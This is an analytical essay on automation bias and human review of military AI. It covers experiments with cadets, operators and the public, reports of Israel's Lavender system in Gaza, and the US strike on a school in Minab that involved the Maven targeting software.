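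Kendall argued in 2023 that "if a human being is in the loop, you will lose", because the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act and a computer perhaps a microsecond. This is a good argument for letting software fly a dogfight, but a much weaker one for letting it choose whom to shoot. Two aircraft 40 miles apart and closing at 1,200 miles an hour take two minutes to meet, and a pilot can use part of that time to consider whether the other aircraft is hostile. The pilot could approve the target and leave all the maneuvering to the software.

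This arrangement needs a radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. If the link fails after the pilot has ordered an attack but before he has approved a launch, the drone must either hold its fire, and perhaps lose the fight, or shoot without his approval. The programmers have to choose between these before the drone takes off.

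## Experiments on how officers use machine advice

A pilot who approves each launch adds judgement only if he usually agrees with the software when it is right and sometimes refuses when it is wrong. Patriot crews accepted a false label in 2003, but one or two accidents are too few to show how often people accept wrong advice. To measure this, researchers give people a military task, show them advice that is sometimes wrong, and count how often they follow it.

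### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten real ones. They had ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft in the five easier rounds, and seven seconds in the five harder ones, where one of the identifying features was completely hidden.

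After answering, people usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice and their first answer stood. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was correct.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn expected those who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, those who knew a little to trust it too much, and those who knew a lot to fall in between. They combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. With other factors held constant, the chance that a person changed their answer after an algorithm's advice rose from 20 per cent at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25 per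 cent, then fell to 16 per cent at the top of the index.

The rise and fall fits the theory, although the most knowledgeable people switched least of all instead of landing in the middle. Few people scored near the top, since only 25 of some 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Half the advice was right, so switching was not necessarily a mistake. The results for people who had done badly during practice are a better sign that knowledge helps. As their background in AI increased, the share of their switches that corrected a mistake rather than created one rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

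Telling people that the algorithm had been thoroughly tested raised switching by less than two percentage points. Most of the public hardly used this evidence of testing, which engineers work hard to produce.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025 researchers gave the same task to cadets at West Point, which trains many of the US Army's officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 236 of the 529 cadets invited completed it, for a tiny amount of course credit. All were taking a compulsory course in international relations, so they came from every field of study. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

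The researchers measured errors only in the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm, because in the harder ones nobody could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Score for knowledge of AI (0 to 1) | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
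| Did not switch when the advice was right, share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted figures allow for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 for the public, do not overlap. The cadets' advantage is also more impressive than it looks, because they gave up correct answers less often even though they were better at the task and so probably had more of them to give up.

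Kahn and colleagues call the last row algorithm aversion, and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. The counts suggest that in many of the cadets' rounds in this row, they already agreed with the algorithm and so had no answer to change. The algorithm was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or 258, and the researchers counted 229 of these as aversion. But cadets who could identify 77 per cent of aircraft unaided would already have agreed with the algorithm in most of the 258. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. The study therefore gives good evidence that cadets over-relied on the algorithm less than the public did, but very little evidence about whether they distrusted it too much.

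The cadets may have done better than the public because of selection, motivation or general military training rather than West Point's lessons in working with AI. Nobody assigned people to West Point at random, and the public had taken the survey in 2022, before chatbots became widely known. Knowledge of AI also did not predict fewer errors once the researchers accounted for whether someone was a cadet. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One, in *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

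The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser was well tested, while the young public sample made almost no distinction. Officers ought to give more weight to a well-tested machine, as the cadets did. In this experiment, however, the "extensively tested" algorithm was right only half the time, like the other one, and the cadets had no way to know this. Officers who learn to rely on test results are trusting whoever ran the tests.

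An algorithm that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question is no better than a coin toss, so the best policy was to ignore it, which favoured sceptical cadets. If the algorithm had been right 95 per cent of the time, the same stubbornness might have led the cadets to many wrong answers.

### Serving personnel

Navy operators search sonar images of the sea floor for threats, often when short of sleep. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) kept 36 active-duty personnel trained for this work awake for about 24 hours. The participants searched realistic images in four sessions, the last at seven in the morning after a night without sleep. In three sessions, software circled likely targets, and the operator had to accept or reject each circle. The software missed some targets and circled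 some harmless objects, at rates the Navy keeps secret.

Operators using the software detected targets as accurately when exhausted as when fresh. But when exhausted, they trusted the software less, although its performance had not changed, and they were worse at telling their correct judgements from their mistakes. This matters because commanders use the operators' confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate an object. The steady accuracy is encouraging, but it may not be due to the software. Nobody worked without it while exhausted, so we can't tell from the experiment how much worse tired operators would have done alone.

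The US Air Force has compared officers with software in a series of experiments called DASH. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* reports that in one experiment, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the software was about as accurate as people. In the next experiment, according to Breaking Defense (2026), at least one program made fewer errors than American, British and Canadian personnel.

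The experiments do not show that an officer can supervise the programs, though. At 36 seconds each, one person would need 60 hours to review 6,000 plans. In one case only 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, although a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. A general told Breaking Defense (2025) that the companies had no time in their two weeks of coding to build in "all the checks and balances".

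Senior officers say they would be cautious about trusting machines. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in imaginary military systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average trust was 0.68 when a person shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. It fell to 0.47 for systems that would kill the most civilians. These ratings measure attitudes rather than behaviour, and an officer who sincerely distrusts autonomous weapons may still approve a machine's recommendation when tired.

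### From a survey to a war

Cadets' mistakes in identifying aircraft in a 12-minute survey have no deadly consequences. Lushenko notes that his own survey also lacks the anxiety and lost sleep of a crisis. Real danger might make people more careful, or might leave them with less attention for checking. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports that random advice from a robot reduced accuracy by about 20 per cent in simulated decisions about killing. But participants were less willing to reverse a judgement that someone was a civilian ally than one that someone was an enemy, so bad advice may more easily prevent a justified shot than cause a wrongful one.

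The aircraft survey probably understates automation bias. People had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an air-defence operator often sees the machine's label first. The algorithm also had no track record, whereas a machine in service may have been right for months.

A medical experiment came closer to this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the system was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The radiologists were professionals doing their own job, and the effect was much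 larger than among the cadets. But nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, which is a high rate for a system in use.

### What hurrying costs

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. If a reviewer with enough time catches 80 per cent of the errors, 10 get through. If a hurried reviewer catches 20 per cent, 40 get through. These numbers are invented to illustrate the effect of review time, and no experiment described here measured either rate.

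If a careful review takes ten minutes and a hurried one takes 30 seconds, one officer needs about 167 hours to review all 1,000 recommendations carefully and just over eight hours to rush through them. A commander can reduce errors by assigning more reviewers or accepting fewer recommendations. The review times reported in Gaza are a reason to ask which of these steps a headquarters has taken.

A more accurate machine can let more errors through if the person reviewing its advice becomes less careful. If a machine makes 50 errors and the reviewer catches 80 per cent, 10 get through. If programmers halve the errors to 25 but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 20 per cent, 20 get through. At that catch rate, the machine would have to make fewer than 13 errors for fewer than 10 to get through. This could happen in practice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which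 people followed bad advice more often when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Judging a reviewer requires knowing how many sound recommendations they reject as well as their catch rate. Someone who rejected every second recommendation without looking would stop about 25 of the 50 errors, but also about 475 sound recommendations, which in air defence would include some to fire at real missiles.

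### Remedies

The cadets' results are consistent with a benefit from training, but they do not separate it from other possible causes. The radiologists' results suggest that experience with the task helps a great deal but still leaves many errors. Hawley recommends giving Patriot crews practice on hard cases, which is more specific than a general course on AI. Researchers could test his advice by giving that practice to a randomly chosen half of a group of crews and comparing how many planted errors each half catches.

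**Displays that show uncertainty.** A warning that the machine's output is uncertain can help only people who heed it, and the cadets responded to information about reliability much more than the public did. The warning must also be accurate, and after a distribution shift a machine may report high confidence in a wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

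**Forced delays.** The invented example makes a delay look very effective only because it assumes that more time improves the catch rate. Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds raised switching by about 3.5 percentage points, but they both shortened the time and hid part of the aircraft, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. More time would not have helped anyone see a covered feature. A delay is useful when the officer has something else to check, such as a flight schedule or a recent photograph, and the target will still be there afterwards.

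**Independent second review.** Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs make people verify the machine's output independently. This is fairly good support for adding an independent second reviewer. The number of reviewers matters less than their independence and the time they have. With the invented rates, two hurried reviewers who miss errors independently let 32 errors through, while one careful reviewer lets 10 through. It would take eight hurried reviewers to let through fewer than 10. If the second reviewer sees that the first has approved, he may miss the same errors and add almost nothing. He should record his own judgement before he sees the machine's answer or his colleague's.

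Some tasks go better when a person is removed from the immediate decision. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy can judge this from many launches with clear results. Targeting rarely provides such a record, since nobody may ever find out whether the people in a destroyed building were fighters.

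A headquarters could still measure its own reviewers by planting recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many they reject. This would replace the invented 80 and 20 per cent with real figures, and the occasional errors might also keep reviewers alert. The headquarters would need a reliable way to stop the planted recommendations from being carried out, because some reviewers would approve them.

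## Lavender: machine-made lists of suspected fighters in Gaza

Unnamed Israeli officers said that in October 2023 the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) checked several hundred names that a computer system called Lavender had picked out as members of armed groups in Gaza. They said that about 90 per cent were right and that the army then largely stopped checking the other names. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) reported this account in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. Its sources were six intelligence officers who said they had worked with AI that produced targets. The IDF denies most of what they told Abraham.

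### From phone data to a list of names

In earlier wars, the officers said, the IDF bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An analyst first had to confirm the person's rank, find his address and phone number, and find out when he was at home. Analysts could do this for a few dozen people. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in Israel, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever his rank. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it did not know who most of them were.

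Lavender reportedly supplied the names in four steps:

1. Data scientists gave the program records of people whom Israeli intelligence already counted as members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group.
2. The program looked for features that these people shared, such as patterns of communication.
3. It searched for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100.
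4. Officers set a threshold, and everyone who scored above it became a potential target.

Human Rights Watch (2024) identified positive-unlabelled learning as the technique Lavender probably used. A spam filter usually learns from messages that people have marked as either spam or harmless. In positive-unlabelled learning, the program has confirmed examples of only one kind, here the known members. Everyone else is an unsorted mixture of civilians and undiscovered members. The program can measure how closely a person resembles the known members, but it has no confirmed examples of people who resemble them for innocent reasons, such as a member's brother.

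About two weeks into the war, after the check of several hundred names, the army reportedly let officers treat Lavender's labels almost as orders. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that for junior targets he only checked that the person was a man, often by listening to the person's voice, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. He spent about 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day, and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

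Other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a listed man appeared to enter his family's home. The officers then compared the number of civilians they expected to kill with a preset limit. Two of them said the limit for a junior member was 15 or 20 early on. B. said it later fell to five and rose again.

### The IDF's account

A statement by the IDF (2024), updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence. Under the IDF's rules, being listed in the database is never enough to make someone a target. An analyst must identify the target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after a separate assessment in each case of the expected harm to civilians.

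In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF went further and said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict who is one. This is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of data science at Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. He described a tool that rates people by how closely they resemble known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He also stressed that people make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes he was describing Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. The denial might therefore be literally true of Lavender, but not of everything the army uses.

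The rest of the denial is mostly about rules, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate, because a rule requiring an independent examination does not show how long anyone spent on one.

Some of the officers' claims are also better supported than others. Four of them gave the figure of 37,000 people flagged, but the 20-second figure came from B. alone. They also disagreed about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior members lasted only for the first week or two, while another said the army began tracking everyone on Lavender's list some weeks into the war. The 37,000 figure is therefore a count of people the system flagged, not of people the army bombed.

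A separate Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted, drew on documents and more than a dozen people familiar with the IDF's systems. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, senior officers had argued among themselves about whether the machines' recommendations received enough scrutiny. This makes the general complaint more credible but does not confirm the 20-second figure.

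### What the reported figures imply

If Lavender flagged 37,000 people and 90 per cent of the labels were right, about 3,700 people were wrongly flagged. At 20 seconds per person, reviewing the whole list would take about 206 hours, so ten officers could finish in a day. The check could remove any women from the list, but it could not detect men who had been wrongly flagged.

At ten minutes each, the review would take about 6,200 hours, or 12 days for 50 analysts working ten hours a day. Ten minutes may not be enough, but the army had evidence that some kind of fuller review would work. Analysts who examined the sample by hand had disagreed with the machine about one name in ten, so they could presumably have found many of the 3,700 in the same way. Analysts were able to check the labels, and a man asleep at home does not require as fast a decision as a missile in flight. Commanders set the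 pace, and B. said that superiors shouted at his unit for more targets. Another officer argued that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time.

Automation bias does not fully explain such short checks. The officers reportedly had permission not to look more closely, and training them to be more sceptical would not change that.

### Why the 90 per cent could not be relied on later

Sampling error is the smallest problem with the accuracy estimate. If the sample was 400 names and 360 were right, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 87 to 93 per cent, which means 2,600 to 4,800 errors among 37,000 names. But that range applies only if the analysts drew their sample from those 37,000 names. B. said that 37,000 was the peak and that the number kept changing with the threshold. Officers lowered the threshold on days without enough targets.

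If the score has any value, people with lower scores are less likely to be fighters, so each reduction adds names that are worse than the ones before. Invented numbers show how much this can matter:

| Score | People flagged | Fighters | Others | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| 70 to 79 | 17,000 | 10,200 | 6,800 | 40% |
| Whole list at a threshold of 70 | 37,000 | 28,200 | 8,800 | 24% |

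A sample taken at a threshold of 80 would correctly show 90 per cent accuracy. An officer who kept using that figure after the threshold was lowered to 70 would underestimate the errors on his list by more than half.

The data changed as well. In a 2021 book on military AI, the commander of Unit 8200 listed features that could raise a person's score in a system of this kind, including changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. On 13 October 2023 Israel ordered the more than one million people in northern Gaza to move south. Families had to change addresses, and one of Abraham's sources said that people in Gaza swapped and lost phones all the time during the war. If Lavender used such features, this was a severe distribution shift, because behaviour that had been unusual among civilians became normal. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes involved a phone that a Hamas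 member had given to a son, a brother or some other man.

Even an unchanged program becomes less accurate if fighters become rarer among the people it scores. Suppose the list holds 33,300 fighters and 3,700 people who are not fighters. If half the fighters die or go into tunnels without their phones, and the program keeps flagging the same 3,700 others, the share of wrong names rises from 10 to 18 per cent.

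The army could have kept its figure up to date by sampling again after every change and sampling the newly added names separately. Checking 300 of the new names, at an hour each, would take 30 analysts one ten-hour day.

### What counts as a fighter

According to Abraham, the sample tested whether Lavender had correctly identified a person's "affiliation with Hamas". Hamas also governed Gaza and employed its police. The IDF states a narrower legal test, under which a lawful target is a member of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or someone who takes a direct part in hostilities.

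The two definitions can produce very different error rates from the same sample. If 360 of 400 people have some affiliation with Hamas, but 60 of those are police officers or civil defence workers who do not fight, the system is 90 per cent accurate by the first definition and 75 per cent by the second. On a list of 37,000 people, those rates would mean 3,700 errors by the first definition and 9,250 by the second.

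A person who worked with the data scientists said that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry, which Hamas ran. He objected that this taught the program to look for people who communicate as civilians do. If the analysts who checked the sample used the same broad definition, they would have counted such people as correctly identified, and their 90 per cent accuracy figure would not have reflected the problem.

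### Which decisions belonged to whom

Abraham's sources attribute the main choices to quite different people:

| Decision | Who reportedly made it |
|---|---|
| Make every member of the military wing a target, whatever his rank | Commanders |
| Count civil defence workers as members in the training data | Data scientists |
| Lower the threshold when targets ran short | Officers, under pressure from above |
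| Accept an error rate of about 10 per cent without a fuller check | Commanders |
| Allow 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior member | Commanders, with approval from the army's international law department |
| Add about 1,200 people to the tracking software in one day | One officer, on his own initiative |

Programmers had the most influence through the training labels, where commanders were least likely to notice it. A commander who lowers a threshold from 80 to 70 knows that he will get more names, but the labels largely determine whether those names belong to fighters or to policemen. B. noticed only when the machine began to list police officers and civil defence staff. Commanders could have asked about this beforehand, and the people who built the system could have warned them.

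The commanders' choices probably affected the number of civilian deaths much more than the program's errors did. One officer gave the example of a home with one Hamas member and ten civilians. If 100 strikes each kill the flagged man and ten others, and ten of the flagged men are not fighters, the strikes kill 90 fighters and 1,010 civilians. A program that made no errors would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and save 110 of those civilians. The other 900 would still die in strikes on correctly identified men, because commanders had decided that killing a junior fighter justified killing ten civilians.

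### Legal and military assessments

The laws of war presume that a person is a civilian. Human Rights Watch argues that Lavender undermines this presumption by treating ordinary behaviour as grounds for suspicion, though the organisation could not document when the army used the system or what other intelligence the officers used alongside it. Taylor Kate Woodcock, a lawyer, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, published a paper on Lavender in June 2026. They argue in an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), that using such software leads to systematic violations of the law.

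A 10 per cent error rate does not by itself settle whether using Lavender was lawful, because commanders have to act on the information they have and human analysts make mistakes too. But the law also requires commanders to take all feasible precautions. An army would have trouble meeting that requirement if it knew that one label in ten was wrong and told analysts who could find the errors not to look. If analysts examined each name, as the IDF says they did, this objection largely does not apply.

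B. also defended Lavender by saying that he trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". This is a serious argument, and an army could test it by having analysts and the program judge the same people and comparing their errors. Without the analysts' error rate, nobody can tell whether Lavender was better or worse than the analysts it replaced.

Even if Lavender was more accurate than human analysts, it may have made the war deadlier. If analysts misidentify 20 per cent of 50 targets, they make ten mistakes, while a program that misidentifies 10 per cent of 37,000 makes 3,700. Ben Daniel makes this case in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026). He notes that the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014, and he thinks killing on this scale would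 have been impossible without AI. But his own evidence suggests that the government might have bombed heavily even without a list. By one Israeli newspaper's account, Prime Minister Netanyahu heard in the first days that the army lacked 5,000 approved targets, and replied that he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a 2024 assessment from the British defence institute RUSI, judged that the IDF had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. It added that nobody could fully verify the reports unless the IDF gave access to its systems.

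In 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary with 24 anonymous Israeli witnesses, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. According to WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026), the witnesses describe widespread use of AI to gather intelligence on potential targets, much of it faulty. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the filmmakers offered no independent verification and did not ask the IDF to respond before publication. It also points out that the witnesses cover many different subjects, so not all 24 corroborate each claim. Abraham also reported the 2024 investigation, and because the witnesses in both are anonymous, outsiders cannot tell whether some of them are the same people.

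The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* argues that most of the witnesses were intelligence officers, who prepare assessments but do not make the final decision to strike. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that some had been involved in final authorisation. The objection matters for claims about why commanders approved particular strikes, but much less for claims about Lavender, because the IDF's own rules make intelligence officers responsible for identifying targets, and they would know how carefully they did it. The IDF's updated statement repeats those rules but gives no error rate, threshold or review time.

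## Maven and the strike on the school in Minab

American commanders also say that people make the final decision about the targets their software proposes. This did not prevent two Tomahawk cruise missiles from hitting an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. The missiles killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

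The Pentagon began a full inquiry in March but has not published its findings. Outsiders know them mainly from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It was based partly on interviews with officials involved in the inquiry. CNN had published its own account in July, citing three anonymous sources. Some of the same people may have spoken to both Bloomberg and CNN, so the two accounts may not be fully independent.

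### From data feeds to ranked targets

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, is a decision-support system. US Central Command, which carried out the strike, used it to prepare the campaign. The process, which the military calls the kill chain, runs roughly as follows:

1. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, including satellite images, surveillance and existing intelligence records.
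2. It helps planners generate a list of possible targets and rank them.
3. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers and lawyers review the proposed targets.
4. Commanders approve the targets, and crews launch the weapons.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used the language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. (Anthropic, which makes Claude, fell out with the Pentagon over limits on the model's use.) Bloomberg reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in those 24 hours. The closeness of the two figures does not show that the software proposed every target the Americans hit. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day, so the first day was roughly three times as busy as the average.

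Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. That work includes checking how each target fits the aims of the operation. The figure does not show how long anyone spent reviewing a particular target, such as the school.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that the military's AI systems help people process large amounts of information quickly, and that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. Cooper's statement may well be true, but the inquiry had to find out what the people with that authority knew when they used it.

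### How the school stayed on a list of military sites

The change in the site is the best-supported part of the story, because anyone can check it in commercial satellite images. In 2013 the school shared a compound with a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. Other accounts date the separation to 2015 or 2017, still years before the 2026 strike. By 2018 the walls were brightly painted and there was a soccer pitch. According to LiFO's *CNN για πλήγμα στο σχολείο στο Ιράν*, a Greek summary of CNN's report, images from December 2025 showed dozens of people playing in the school yard.

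The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying reporting by the Washington Post, said that the school might still be affiliated with the Guards' navy. Yeniçağ's *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş* reports that Cooper told Congress the school stood on an active Guards missile base. If he meant that the school was still inside the base, the images do not support him. An affiliation with the navy would not make the pupils lawful targets. The base next door could be a lawful target, and American forces were attacking it that morning.

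At least one American analyst noticed the change. Officials told Bloomberg that the analyst recorded it in 2019 in a system not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. CNN also reported that the finding was in a separate tool and never reached the main database. The database continued to list the site as a Guards facility.

The record carried a warning about its age. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, the old intelligence came from two databases, MIDB and MARS, the AI-powered system meant to replace it. Both flagged some Iranian target records as outdated and in need of review. LiFO adds that a senior officer had to approve putting a flagged site on the strike list. Cohen (2026), in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, repeats CNN's finding that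 senior commanders bypassed the warnings, for "expediency" according to two of CNN's sources. Many outlets have repeated this account, but it rests on CNN's three sources.

Analysts updated some records before the war, starting with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that posed the most direct threat to American forces, according to 袁 (2026), *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a summary by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. This order was reasonable because a launcher's position can be wrong within hours. But many lower-priority records were still out of date when the campaign began, some by a decade, and commanders used them anyway.

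Two details do not fit this account. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff relied on satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. Images of that age would date from about 2019, when the wall and the soccer pitch were already there. The images may have been older than reported or too coarse, or perhaps nobody recognised what they showed. Newser, summarising other reporting, says that the military had listed the building as a factory and may have confused it with an arms depot nearby. If so, the record's age alone does not explain the error. The inquiry's full report could presumably settle both points.

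### The reviewers who did not see the file

Human Rights Watch had credited American forces with better targeting in recent years. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists three improvements: the use of several intelligence sources, teams that advise on where civilians are, and confirmation that a target is a lawful military objective. The Biden administration had built up these teams after American forces misidentified a target in Kabul in August 2021 and killed ten civilians in a drone strike. The Kabul strike shows that people can misidentify a target even when they don't have a thousand to approve.

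Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of them. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that staffing across several teams fell by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team shrank from ten members to one. That team did not review the Minab site. Officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning.

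Such a review was routine but not compulsory, and Bloomberg says it is unclear whether it would have raised doubts about the site. Still, a team assigned to map a target's civilian surroundings would probably have looked at a recent picture. The cuts also mattered because the remaining reviewers were not independent. Officials said confidence in the military classification remained high throughout the process. If an imagery specialist, a lawyer and a commander all start from the same record, their three approvals may be little more reliable than a single approval.

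Witnesses raised this problem in Congress on 16 September, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The people in the kill chain at Minab had the power to refuse, but little reason to do so unless somebody showed them the soccer pitch.

### The dead, and the unpublished inquiry

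Iranian authorities reported the first strikes in the area at about 10:45 on Saturday morning, the start of the Iranian working week. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* describes satellite images showing at least six precise hits inside the naval compound and another on the school.

Reports of the death toll differ. Iranian state media gave 182 dead, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, and Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. The Newswav report gives 175. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, attributes a toll of at least 168 people to UN and Iranian officials. Some of the disagreement may come from careless copying, since 168 appears both as the number of children and as the number of all the dead.

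American investigators quickly identified the basic mistake. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that their preliminary findings were that the United States was responsible for the strike and that Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the target database. The government has not publicly accepted responsibility. An officer from outside Central Command submitted findings in April, but the command has held on to them. An American official told CNN that the failures went back years and needed more examination.

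The military normally also asks the DIA to study all the intelligence about an important strike. According to Cohen's sources, it had not done so for Minab as of early July. They also said Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what it learned from interviews, although other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. The official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the DIA's review. That could justify using a different investigator, but it is a poor reason to withhold information about a known hazard from people who might repeat the mistake.

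In October The Straits Times ran a Bloomberg report, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, which said that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the findings on the strike until after the elections at the earliest. Bills in both houses of Congress would force their release. On 22 November, 72news.ru reported, citing The Atlantic, that the Pentagon had still not said what caused the strike (*Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии*, 2026).

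In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, the Hindustan Times reported. The finding covered the Minab strike and a second strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd. The mission's report is not legally binding. It said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". CNN's account of the bypassed warnings would, if correct, support that judgement, because people who know that a file is out of date have reason to check it.

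### Bad data, misplaced trust or too little time

The mistake depended on an incorrect record. If somebody had corrected it in 2019, the school would probably not have been on the list. The failure was less accidental than the phrase "bad data" suggests, because the military had the right information in a different system and had been warned that the record needed checking. Whoever left the two systems unconnected shaped the decision to strike, much as the programmers of a missile battery shape decisions to fire when they choose what appears on the screen. Commanders then decided to use the record without checking it.

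Officials told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg could not establish why. A Palantir spokesperson responded that the company was not responsible for the data or for spotting faults in it, and that nothing showed its software was at fault.

Both may be right. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but that users often form ideas about such software that differ from the contract. The staff at Central Command apparently took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, which was reasonable only if Maven was checking the records. Their error differs somewhat from the automation bias of the Patriot crews, who accepted a false label on a screen.

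Maven may have passed what engineers call verification but failed validation. It could have met a specification that left out a check its users needed and thought they had. Palantir has employees at Central Command's headquarters, some of them former senior officers, who keep the software running. They and the officers who trained the users were well placed to find out what users believed.

Palantir later added such a check. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new feature re-examines the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target, and that it has caught some anomalies. If this is true, other target files also contained errors, and software could have helped to find them. A program can compare the dates of 1,000 records without the fatigue that affects people. Central Command seems to have trusted its software too much for a task the software did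 not do, and to have failed to use it for one that suited it well.

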